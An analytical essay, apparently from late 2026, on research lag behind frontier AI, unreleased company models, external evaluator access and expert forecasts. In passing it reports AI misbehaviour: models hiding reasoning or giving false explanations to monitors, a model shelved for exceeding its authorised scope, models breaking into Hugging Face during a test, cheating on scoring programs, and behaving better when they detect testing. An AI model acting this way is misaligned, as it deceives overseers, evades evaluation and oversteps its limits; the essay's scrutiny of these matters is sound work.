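|---|---|---|
| Distance from the frontier during the test | 8–9 months | 3 months |
| From test to publication (assumed) | 6 months | 6 months |
| From publication to citation (assumed) | 12 months | 12 months |
| **Total when cited** | **26–27 months** | **21 months** |

So an official who reads a statement about "AI" in that report may be learning what the best models could do roughly two years earlier.

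The calculation assumes steady progress, although the frontier moves in jumps when companies release new models. It also applies a recent rate of progress to papers that go back to 2022. At the 12.5 points a year that Gringras and Salahshoor measured over a longer period, the first step would take ten months instead of eight or nine. The year before citation is only an illustration, since officials may cite a paper within weeks or keep citing it for a decade. Adding typical delays together does not give the exact median of the total.

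The unknown test dates affect the total less than they affect the gap itself. If researchers ran their tests a full year before publication, the first step would shrink to about three months and the second would grow to twelve, but the total would still be about 27 months. The test date matters more for determining whether the delay comes from slow publishing or from the choice of model.

### Journals, preprints and clinical trials

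A simpler approach is to count the days since a model's release and ignore capability. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) did this for 40 studies that appeared between July 2025 and July 2026. The newest model in each study had a median age of 281 days when the study appeared. The median was 395 days for the 25 journal articles and 56 days for the 14 preprints.

Iacono chose the 40 studies to cover a wide range of subjects and types of publication. They are not a random sample, so the medians cannot be taken as averages for journals or preprints in general. He also coded the studies alone, with help from an AI model. But the list shows that a recent publication date does not guarantee a recent model. The newest models in three preprints posted on the same day in July 2026 were already between 455 and 722 days old. Only three of the 40 studies clearly repeated any of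 their tests on a newer model before the study came out.

For *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) collected 11,628 records from January 2023 to June 2026 from PubMed, the main database of medical research. They could identify a model and its release date in 5,775 of them. The average time from the release of the newest model identified in each record to publication rose from about four months (1.33 quarters) at the start of 2023 to about eighteen months (6.08 quarters) in the second quarter of 2026.

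Some increase in the lag was inevitable because ChatGPT was only a few months old at the start of 2023, so nobody could have published a study of a two-year-old version. The lag also grows when researchers keep using a model that its developer no longer updates. Bin Tareaf and colleagues estimate that the lag would have reached almost 11 quarters if researchers had kept using the same mix of models as in 2023. Researchers did move to newer models, but this offset only 56% of the expected increase.

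Randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets to use the AI, tested some of the oldest models. The median trial tested a model released 21 months before publication, compared with three months for preprints. Only 84 of the 11,628 records were randomised trials. Doctors usually trust these trials more than other studies because they can show whether using AI changes the results. So the strongest medical evidence tends to cover models that have already been replaced.

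Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute the lag in randomised trials to researchers' choice of models rather than to how long trials take. They found that 62% of randomised trials tested a model family that its developer had stopped updating, compared with 16% of preprints. Among studies of families still under development, trials were no further behind than other research.

Bin Tareaf and colleagues' results are good evidence that trials lag behind current models, but I would not put much weight on this explanation for the lag. The comparison includes only 22 trials, and the method makes slow trials hard to detect. If a study names GPT-4, they assume that it used the latest GPT-4 release available at publication, so a trial that began with the original version two years earlier looks almost up to date. A trial that began with GPT-3.5 in 2023 may count as research on an abandoned model because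 it took so long to finish.

Half of the randomised trials also did not specify in the title or abstract which model version they tested, compared with 17% of studies that set out to compare models. As in Gringras and Salahshoor's audit, this makes the lag harder to measure, because a paper that mentions only "ChatGPT" could be about any of several very different models.

### Which old findings still hold?

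None of this shows that the papers are wrong. A careful study of GPT-4 is still good evidence about that model. Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat any of the tests on newer models, so they do not know how many conclusions would change.

How quickly a finding ages depends on what it is about. Iacono suggests that claims about models' current abilities and rankings go out of date fastest. Findings about the kinds of mistakes models make may last longer, and findings about people, such as how far students trust a chatbot, may last longer still. This is sensible, but he has not tested it. Even findings about people can become outdated if a new model is good enough to change how people use it.

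Some findings about older AI models still hold for newer ones, though others don't. For example, researchers in finance and other fields often use AI models to turn text into numbers, such as a score for how positive a company sounds. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that models from different companies disagree about such scores, and that newer models disagree less than older ones but still disagree. On one measure, the scores from two leading models had a correlation of only 0.61.

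Results on mental health held up less well. *CARE-MH* (2026) repeated earlier tests of how AI models respond to people seeking help. Many scores changed considerably when the tested models were replaced with newer versions. Scores also changed when a newer AI model graded the same answers. Comparing old scores with new ones is therefore risky, because part of the apparent progress may come from the grader.

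Software shows a larger change. Iacono cites OpenAI's own results on SWE-bench Verified, where GPT-4o scored 33.2% and GPT-5 scored 74.9%. The tests used different prompts and tools, so not all of the difference comes from the model. But a manager who decided in 2024 that AI was not good enough at fixing bugs would have had good reason to check again a year later.

Repeating a test is the best way to find out whether its conclusion still holds, but this is often impossible because companies retire old models. Without the old models, researchers cannot tell whether a new result differs because of the model or because of a change in the method. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) found that ten of the 15 models named in the study were no longer available to query.

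Academics can sometimes keep up. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) tested six models in August 2026, added five newer ones available in September, and reported the two groups separately. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra soon after its release. Zyskind asked models about research questions that nobody had yet studied. When asked directly whether the questions were open, Astra recognised that 98% of them were, but it made this clear in only 8% of its ordinary answers. Across 22 models, the more capable ones judged more accurately but also had a larger gap between their judgement and what they told the user. A study of a single old model could not have found this trend, and its readers might have assumed that better models would solve the problem.

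### The case for cheaper models and slower research

Many people use free or inexpensive versions of AI, so a study of one can be more useful to them than a study of the best model available. A hospital that can afford only a small model needs to know how well that model works. Gringras and Salahshoor planned to measure how far papers were behind the best reasonably priced model, but they lacked the historical prices. Their audit therefore measures how far papers were behind the best public models rather than the ones most people use.

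This is a good defence of research on cheap models, but a weaker defence of research on old ones, because companies replace their cheap models too. Users can learn little about the free chatbots of 2026 from a 2026 paper about GPT-3.5. The argument also doesn't justify drawing conclusions about AI in general from tests of a cheap model.

Cost also limits academic studies. *Same Text, Different Numbers* notes that running leading models on samples of the usual size can be prohibitively expensive. Its own check of newer models used only 250 company calls. Researchers may reasonably prefer a large study of a cheaper model to a small study of the best one, particularly if they want to detect rare mistakes.

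The case for slow publication is that it gives other people time to find errors. Iacono, who produced his paper in two days with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, warns that a wrong date or an invented source can pass quickly from an AI search into the calculations and then into the text. He thinks fast preprints and slower journal articles should complement each other. He would have preprints report test results with their dates, and journals examine the methods and what the results mean. I find this convincing, although none of the three audits measures how many errors peer review catches in AI research.

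The audits are all preprints, and they have weaknesses that peer reviewers might have challenged. But preprints can improve without journal review. Gringras and Salahshoor posted their first public version in May 2026, and by September they had added a statistical test that they had planned but left out.

Academic research is also valuable because its authors do not work for the companies they study. Julia Powles, a law professor at UCLA, told Axios that peer-reviewed studies are necessary because the only checks on AI development are inside the companies (*AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up*, 2026). This is an exaggeration, since external evaluators also test models, but they need the companies' cooperation to test a model before release. An independent study of last year's model can still reveal a problem that a company missed or preferred not to publish.

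Some questions take time to answer. A benchmark can show within hours whether a model gives the right diagnosis, but not whether doctors will follow good advice, ignore it or gradually lose their own skills. Bin Tareaf and colleagues suggest designing trials so that researchers can switch to a newer model partway through. This would keep the evidence more current, but the results would describe a mixture of models, making it harder to tell how well any one of them worked.

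## What can outsiders find out about unreleased models?

Companies often have better models than the ones academics can test. Outsiders can sometimes work out the minimum time a company had a model before releasing it. It is much harder to tell how capable the unreleased models are, since nearly all the evidence comes from the companies or their employees.

### Why companies hold models back

Some delay before release is unavoidable. The AI Frontiers commentary *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) points out that companies spend months testing and refining the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini before releasing them. If the tests reveal a danger that staff can't quickly fix, the company may postpone or cancel the release.

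Competition gives companies another reason to delay releasing a model. A model that can write software and run experiments speeds up its owner's research, and would do the same for any rival that bought access. For example, Google trained a coding assistant on its own data and kept it for its engineers, according to AI Frontiers.

Some abilities are also too expensive to sell widely through ordinary subscriptions. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had solved a form of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns how fluids flow. The company reportedly spent millions of dollars and used 10,000 AI agents (models that work through a task with software tools), according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

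An impressive result from inside a company may come from a newer, unreleased model, a version of a public model without its safety restrictions, or a very large computing budget. Outsiders with enough money could reproduce a result that needed only a public model and a lot of computing, but not one that needed an unreleased model.

### How long do companies have models before the public does?

Outsiders can use dates to estimate how long a company had a model before releasing it. If the earliest public evidence of the model comes from day E and the company releases it on day R, the company had it for at least R − E days before release. The evidence can be an external evaluator's test, a company's safety warning or a published result.

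In a recent example, Reuters reported on 7 August 2026 that OpenAI could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, would reach the "critical" level of cyber risk in OpenAI's safety rules. OpenAI began releasing Astra to selected customers on 3 September, so it had had the model for at least 27 days by then. The actual gap must be longer, because OpenAI needed a working model before it could assess the risk.

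The Navier–Stokes result gives a longer minimum, 11 weeks, for the time between a model's use and its release. The programmer Willison (2026) noted in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* on 8 September that OpenAI had used an unreleased model. OpenAI used the same model for a large collection of mathematics papers in October, and on 24 November the news site Axios still described the model behind such results as unreleased.

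These dates give only the minimum time that a company had a model before releasing it. To find the maximum, outsiders would need to know when training finished or when staff first used the model, and only the company has those records. The dates are also a poor guide to ability. The best public model's score on Epoch AI's index has been rising by about 14 points a year, or about 3 points in 11 weeks, but an unreleased model could be much further ahead, or ahead in only one subject.

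Companies also don't always release models in order of ability. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it had another model that had performed at gold-medal level on problems from a leading mathematics competition. AI Frontiers reported that the public would not get that model for months. Anyone who judged OpenAI's progress in mathematics by GPT-5 alone would have underestimated it.

Leaks sometimes reveal models that companies have not announced. In July 2025, a US government employee accidentally exposed access to at least 52 of xAI's internal language models, according to AI Frontiers. The leak shows how many internal versions a company can have, but not how good they are. Some may have been experiments or near-copies of one another.

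### What came out in autumn 2026?

Five pieces of evidence from autumn 2026 suggest that unreleased models were well ahead of public ones. Outsiders can check some of this evidence much better than the rest.

| Claim | What outsiders can check | Who has checked it | What is still only claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis | The whole proof, by computer | Volunteers and several independent programs | Which Claude model, how much it contributed, and at what cost |
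| An unreleased OpenAI model produced 722 mathematics manuscripts | The arguments, by computer where OpenAI supplied formal proofs | Proof-checking software for the formal proofs; the others need human readers | How much human help and computing power the work took |
| OpenAI's newer models are much better at predicting text | Very little, because the test data come from OpenAI's own code | OpenAI | The scores and the abilities that OpenAI links to them |
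| Employees think some internal models are too dangerous to release | The companies' public replies | A reporter, through interviews | How capable the models are and how badly they behave |
| OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns | Whether the model is on sale | Reporters, through sources | What happened in the internal tests |

#### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, with the help of Claude. Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) reports that he posted a four-page explanation and 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. He gave no conventional written proof. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician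 claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that a machine-written draft ran to more than 250,000 pages and that Alpöge considered it unreadable.

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a given statement, but people still have to confirm that the statement correctly expresses the Riemann Hypothesis. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, explains that this took about a day because Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, already contained a version of the hypothesis that experts had examined. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. Hindustan Times had expected the checking to take weeks.

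Dozens of people ran the code and got the same exported proof, which several checking programs accepted. Independent programmers had written some of these programs in different languages, so a bug in one was unlikely to appear in the others. Two of the programs come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false one. The Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in the result.

Mathematicians still have to understand the argument. To qualify for the Clay Mathematics Institute's $1 million prize, a solution must be published, undergo at least two years of scrutiny and be generally accepted. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* calls the computer check about as close to confirmation as anyone can offer for now.

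Outsiders can verify the proof without knowing anything about the model, but doing so does not show how much of the work Claude did. Alpöge wrote that he had steered the research towards a promising approach and that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end. He also warned that his account of the parts Claude had worked out might make no sense, because he had taken it from a machine-written summary. Antena 3's *Un matematician spune că a rezolvat cu AI unul dintre marile mistere*, which relays a *Washington Post* report, adds that it was unclear how he and Claude had divided the work or how much computing power they had used.

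Even the model's identity is uncertain. Alpöge's announcement did not name a version of Claude, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. Axios later called the model an unreleased "research" version.

In August, Anthropic published an earlier result from an unreleased research version of Claude. It concerned the Riemann hypothesis, the conjecture that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on one line. Mathematicians had proved this for at least 41.6% of them, and Anthropic reported that Claude had raised the figure to 67.2%. Two of the company's mathematicians checked the paper, and Claude also produced a formal proof.

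Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported at the time that the hypothesis was no closer to being solved. Anthropic also said that it did not expect Claude's methods to lead to a proof, according to ETV Bharat. Alpöge dates his discovery to mid-November and describes a different approach. So the fact that the proof surprised outsiders doesn't show that Anthropic had been hiding the answer from them, since the company may have been nearly as surprised as they were.

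#### OpenAI's mathematics papers

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from the unreleased model behind its Navier–Stokes result, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026). Many came with Lean proofs, which others can check as they can Alpöge's. Mathematicians have to read the arguments in the remaining manuscripts. The Next Web reported that OpenAI warned these manuscripts could contain errors.

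If most of the results are correct, the model can clearly do original mathematics. But the number of successes does not show how reliable it is. A model that solved 722 problems out of 1,000 would be much more useful than one that solved 722 out of 100,000, even if the two collections of papers looked the same.

The Navier–Stokes result is also a poor measure of the gap between public and unreleased models. Many people consider it credible, but ETV Bharat noted in November that it still had no formal recognition. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, says OpenAI reached its answer using the same approach he and Alpöge had been following with Claude and OpenAI's Codex, a coding tool. OpenAI denies any wrongdoing. If Buckmaster is right about the approach, people using other AI tools had already done part of the work.

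#### OpenAI's prediction scores

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay called "Perplexity and Intelligence". Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities it gave to the N tokens that actually came next, then:

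log-perplexity = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N

Lower scores are better, and a model that predicted every token with certainty would score zero. The table's scores come from The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). The last column converts them into the typical probability the model gave the correct token, assuming natural logarithms, which are usual in AI research.

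| Model or stage | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began solving OpenAI's open mathematics problems | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects further major abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that these are rare figures on a company's internal progress and that they cover several years of training. But outsiders cannot reproduce them, because OpenAI measured the scores on its own private code, which it had kept out of the training data. Other companies use different test data and may also divide text into tokens differently, so a score of 0.76 from another company would not necessarily mean the same thing.

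Mint's *What is perplexity metric* lists several limits of the measure that Pachocki acknowledges. Perplexity does not correspond directly to any useful task. Step-by-step reasoning makes models much more capable without improving their score. Nobody knows the lowest achievable score, and small improvements in score may bring larger leaps in ability as models approach it. An outsider who knew that a secret model scored 0.72 would still not know what it could do.

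Pachocki wrote that publishing the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but that the need for shared safety measures mattered more, according to Infobae's *OpenAI propuso que las grandes empresas de IA acuerden límites comunes* (2026). Giving up a commercial secret makes the disclosure somewhat more believable. But OpenAI also benefits if investors and customers believe it is far ahead, and the figures support that impression.

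#### What employees told reporters

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, Axios, 24 November 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. The sources said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and many employees no longer believed these could be released safely. Some said the most advanced models hid their reasoning or gave false explanations to the people monitoring them.

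These sources may have seen tests that no outsider can see, and their number makes it unlikely that the story comes from one unhappy employee. But the two dozen accounts are not independent, because colleagues hear the same internal discussions, and the most worried have the strongest reason to talk to a reporter. "Far more powerful" is also ambiguous, since it could mean a large improvement in everything or a dramatic one only in mathematics and hacking.

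The companies' replies fit parts of the account. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security, and that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe". Neither company said in its reply how capable the models are.

Outsiders have even less information about GPT-6.1 Astra. In September, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved the model's planned October release because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Outsiders can see whether OpenAI sells the model, but not how often it exceeded its limits or whether a competitor would have released it anyway.

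### What do external evaluators get to see?

External evaluators are the main outsiders who can test a model before release. Holz argues in *Who checks what AI can do?*, an August 2026 editorial in *Science*, that the most important findings about leading models are the hardest to verify because pre-release test results mostly stay inside the companies. For example, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, outsiders could not have reconstructed what the models had done without OpenAI's records.

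Evaluators often have very little time. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. In a few days, evaluators can run existing tests and look for obvious problems, but they usually cannot design new tests or repeat ones that went wrong.

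Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that, by July 2026, some evaluators said they were getting days to test models when they had once had weeks. Several testers often shared one connection to the model, with a cap on usage.

The type of access matters as much as the time. Charnock and colleagues distinguish three levels:

| Access | What evaluators can do | Main weakness |
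|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Ask questions and read the answers, sometimes with the model's written reasoning or with safety filters off | Results depend heavily on which questions evaluators think to ask |
| Grey-box | Also see the probabilities behind the answers and some internal activity, or train the model further on their own data | Evaluators could work out commercial secrets, such as the model's size |
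| White-box | Also examine and change the model's internal activity, and inspect its safety filters directly | A leak could do the most damage |

Suppose a model does something dangerous once in 1,000 attempts. An evaluator who can only ask questions needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, which may be more than a shared, limited connection allows. With access to the underlying probabilities, the evaluator can sometimes estimate the risk from far fewer attempts. Charnock and colleagues believe companies could manage the security risks of deeper access by keeping the model on their own servers and recording what evaluators do.

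Apollo Research wants more access because some models notice when they are being tested and may behave better as a result. Its paper *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) asks for the model's unedited reasoning, versions with fewer safeguards, permission to train the model further, access to its internal activity, and any tools the developer uses to make a model believe that a test is real. Apollo has an interest in asking for this, since evaluation is its business, but it is hard to see how an evaluator could tell from answers alone that a model suspects a test if the model doesn't say so.

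Evaluators also depend on what companies tell them. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI once told METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. This was better than nothing, but it did not let METR check those results. Even with more time, evaluators may test a version that differs from the one released, because the company may keep changing the model.

Evaluators cannot always publish everything they find. Companies may require non-disclosure agreements or remove sensitive details, sometimes for good reasons, such as to avoid helping people make weapons. Companies also largely choose whether to give evaluators access, and Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that evaluators "have to stay on their good side". An evaluator who criticises one model too harshly may worry about losing access to the next. Readers often cannot tell what an evaluator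 left out, though this does not show that any particular report is biased.

Most external testing also happens shortly before a public release. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argues that this is too late, because a dangerous model could already cause harm during training or internal tests. If companies start keeping their best models internal permanently, as some employees told Mills they might, there may be no release to prompt an external evaluation or a system card. Audits and reporting duties for internal models could fill that gap.

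### What do companies leave out of their safety reports?

System cards are often the public's first detailed evidence about a previously secret model. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) examined how three of these cards described tests of whether a model could help with chemical or biological weapons. They chose the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed of spring 2025, and compared them with STREAM, a checklist of what readers need to know to interpret such tests.

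Sixteen of the 23 criteria in the comparison were partly met by at least one report, but the other seven were met by none. No report gave an example test question, full details of how the testers drew out the model's abilities, or specific results that would have disproved the company's conclusion. Without that last item, readers cannot tell whether a company would have called the model safe regardless of its score.

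Missing details can change what a result seems to mean. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether it was dangerous. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. But the experts had taken a harder version of one test, which makes Gemini look better than it should.

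OpenAI's report gave o3 and an older model, o1, the same score of 59% on a test about fixing laboratory problems, so a reader could have concluded that there had been no progress. OpenAI had used a version in which the models had to choose one correct answer. The test's creators later used a harder version, in which the models had to identify all the correct answers, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%.

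The study covers only three reports, which the companies wrote before STREAM existed, and their reporting may have improved since. The results still show that a company can report a real test score and give readers the wrong idea of what its model can do.

### When evaluators have access but no clear answer

More access would not settle every dispute about a model's abilities. In June 2026, METR published time horizons of 11.3 hours, 71 hours and over 270 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate. The three figures differ because METR scored cheating differently for each.

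A model cheats if, for example, it finds a flaw in the scoring program and gets a pass without doing the task. The estimate of its ability will be lower if this counts as a failure than if it counts as a success. A customer who wanted the work done would call it a failure, but someone worried about hacking might see the trick as evidence of ability. Ignoring the attempts that involved cheating could also skew the estimate, because a model may cheat most on the tasks it finds hardest.

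The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. If time horizons double about every four months, as recent estimates suggest, that gap represents about a year and a half of progress. METR had warned in May that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and two of the three figures exceed that limit. A newspaper could report any of the three accurately, but its readers would get a very different impression of how fast AI is improving depending on which one it chose.

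## Why do company researchers and academics expect different rates of progress?

The heads of the leading AI companies expect much faster progress than most experts do, but there is far less evidence about what their staff expect. Company researchers can see models that academics cannot, which might lead them to forecast progress differently. In one set of interviews, company researchers took the idea of explosive growth more seriously than academics did. Larger surveys either find little difference between industry and universities or don't compare them. The wording of a question can move the average forecast by more than 50 years, far more than any difference these surveys have found between industry and academic researchers.

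### Do the two groups disagree?

Company leaders often make their forecasts in public. *Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025) quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI, who wrote that systems pointing towards AGI were "coming into view", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who said AGI "could come as early as 2026". *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) summarises company leaders' forecasts as human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. But Altman and Amodei have to attract investors and customers, and their employees may not agree with them.

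Barfield contrasts these forecasts with a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society based in the United States. More than three-quarters of respondents agreed that "scaling up current approaches" was unlikely to produce AGI. He gives no breakdown by employer. The question was also about methods rather than dates, so a respondent could agree and still expect a new method to produce AGI within five years. Yann LeCun shared the majority's view while he was chief AI scientist at Meta, so it is not confined to universities.

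*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) compares experts' views by employer. Field surveyed 111 experts, most of whom had published at a leading AI conference, and defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The table gives average agreement with three of the survey's statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

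| Statement | Academics | Industry | AI safety researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 3.18 | 2.93 | 1.86 |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 2.40 | 2.29 | 3.57 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 3.09 | 3.50 | 2.57 |

Academics and people in industry gave similar answers about progress, but safety researchers answered differently from both groups. However, the industry group had at most about 18 people, who could have worked for any company that uses AI, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme.

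Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* covers a much larger survey, conducted by University College London in summer 2024, of 4,260 AI researchers. In it, 51% said AI research would inevitably lead to AGI and 24% disagreed, but the survey did not include a question about when. The difference Tech Brew reports between academics and people in industry is about copyright, with those in industry more willing to let companies train models on any public data.

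The most detailed forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which started in June 2025. Its 339 experts were 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. Murphy and colleagues chose prominent people whom governments might consult, so the panel is not a random sample. Each month, members forecast outcomes that can be checked later, such as a benchmark score in a particular year. They often give low, middle and high estimates, and explain their reasons in writing. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first surveys. LEAP also collects answers to the same questions from 1,400 members of the public and about 60 "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments.

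LEAP's organisers made 408 comparisons between pairs of expert groups in its first three surveys and found statistically significant differences in 32, when chance alone would produce about 20. Computer scientists, economists, policy experts and people in industry therefore had broadly similar expectations. But only 20 of the 76 industry members worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. If those 20 disagreed strongly with the professors, the industry average might not show it.

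The research group AI Impacts, which runs the largest surveys of forecasts, has a similar problem. It invites people who have published at six leading AI venues, and it believes its sample probably under-represents researchers at the leading companies because those companies now publish less there. For its latest survey, in December 2024, it sent 19,874 invitations and analysed 1,580 responses, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report.

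The best evidence of a real divide comes from Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), who interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The interviewees included seven current and four former staff of leading AI companies and nine academics. Academics were more sceptical than company researchers of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI builds successively better AI until the process no longer needs people.

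Only 25 people were interviewed, and ten of them came through personal recommendations or professional connections, so the sample probably favours people who already cared about the subject. Academics in general may also be less sceptical than the word "divide" suggests. In a 2023 survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked researchers about the argument that if AI did nearly all research, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent gave the argument about an even chance of being broadly correct.

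### Five explanations and what they predict

The disagreements, including the one between company leaders and most experts, have at least five possible explanations. More than one may be right, but they predict different things.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| People define AGI differently | Forecasts move closer together when everybody answers the same precise question |
| Insiders have private information | Insiders forecast more accurately, and outsiders move towards them after new releases |
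| People have used different models | Those who use the best available models expect faster progress, wherever they work |
| Optimists choose to work for AI companies | Company researchers were already more optimistic before they joined |
| Money and careers reward certain views | People's forecasts favour whatever benefits them, at least in public |

### Different definitions of AGI

Surveys define advanced AI in very different ways, and their results also vary widely. The last row of the table comes from the news site Cybernews's small poll of 103 AI researchers, described in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*.

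| Survey | What has to happen | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% chance by 2042 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Machines can fully automate every occupation | 50% chance by 2098 |
| LEAP, April–May 2026 | A product outperforms a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of tasks and at no more than five times the cost, and most panel members agree that this is AGI | Median date of 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
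| Cybernews, October 2026 | AI can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not trained for | 22.3% say it already exists |

The first two results come from the same survey but are 56 years apart. The difference is odd because an occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task should also be able to do every job. Grace and colleagues found a gap of more than 60 years in each of the three earlier surveys and could not explain it. Perhaps people imagine the last few jobs to be automated, such as surgeon, more concretely when a survey asks about occupations.

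Forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents for the year when AI would have a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task. They gave others fixed years and asked for the probabilities. The first group's answers implied a 50% chance in 17 years, and the second group's implied 34 years.

LEAP's definition is especially demanding. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree AGI existed before 2100. The 2050 date assumes that this happens. Once the 20% chance that it doesn't is included, AGI becomes more likely than not somewhat later than 2050.

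Definitions could therefore explain part of the gap between the panel and company leaders. In January 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. He did not require it to beat a top professional in every desk job, and he set no limit on its cost.

Different definitions probably don't explain all of the disagreement. LEAP also described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI does years of research in days or weeks and outperforms any human software engineer, which resembles some of the company leaders' forecasts. The average expert predicted that 23% of the panel would say in 2030 that the world most resembled this scenario, and that 28% would choose the slow one. Murphy and colleagues first reported these figures as the probability of each scenario, which is a different quantity,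 and the Institute later corrected the wording. Still, few of these experts seem to have expected most of the panel to agree with the company leaders by 2030.

### Do insiders know something that outsiders don't?

Company insiders have private information, and they may soon have more. Half of the 20 people who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer expected companies to keep models in-house if they can do AI research.

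Early access to models can explain only part of the difference, however. The head starts that outsiders can confirm are weeks or months, as with GPT-6 Astra and OpenAI's mathematics model. Seeing next year's model now might justify moving a forecast forward by about a year. It would not justify a difference of two decades unless the person had also learned something about later progress, for example from internal results showing that AI was speeding up AI research.

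Outsiders have moved towards the insiders' view after some releases. In surveys by Grace and colleagues, the year by which respondents gave AI a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task barely changed between 2016 and 2022, from 2061 to 2060. It was 2047 in October 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and 2042 in December 2024. Forecasts for specific tasks changed much less. Across 32 tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the expected date became one year earlier on average, and for 11 of them it became later.

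LEAP's members also changed their minds slightly. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, they rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, where level 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between the two groups roughly halved, as one would expect if the superforecasters were learning what the experts already knew.

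But outsiders' forecasts don't always shift in the same direction. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines*, a post that tracks the dates given by well-known forecasters, finds that they expected AGI sooner in 2023 and 2024, later in 2025, and sooner again in early 2026. If they were mainly missing secret progress, a year of new releases probably wouldn't have made them expect AGI later. Outsiders who know that companies are hiding better models can also allow for this before those models are released.

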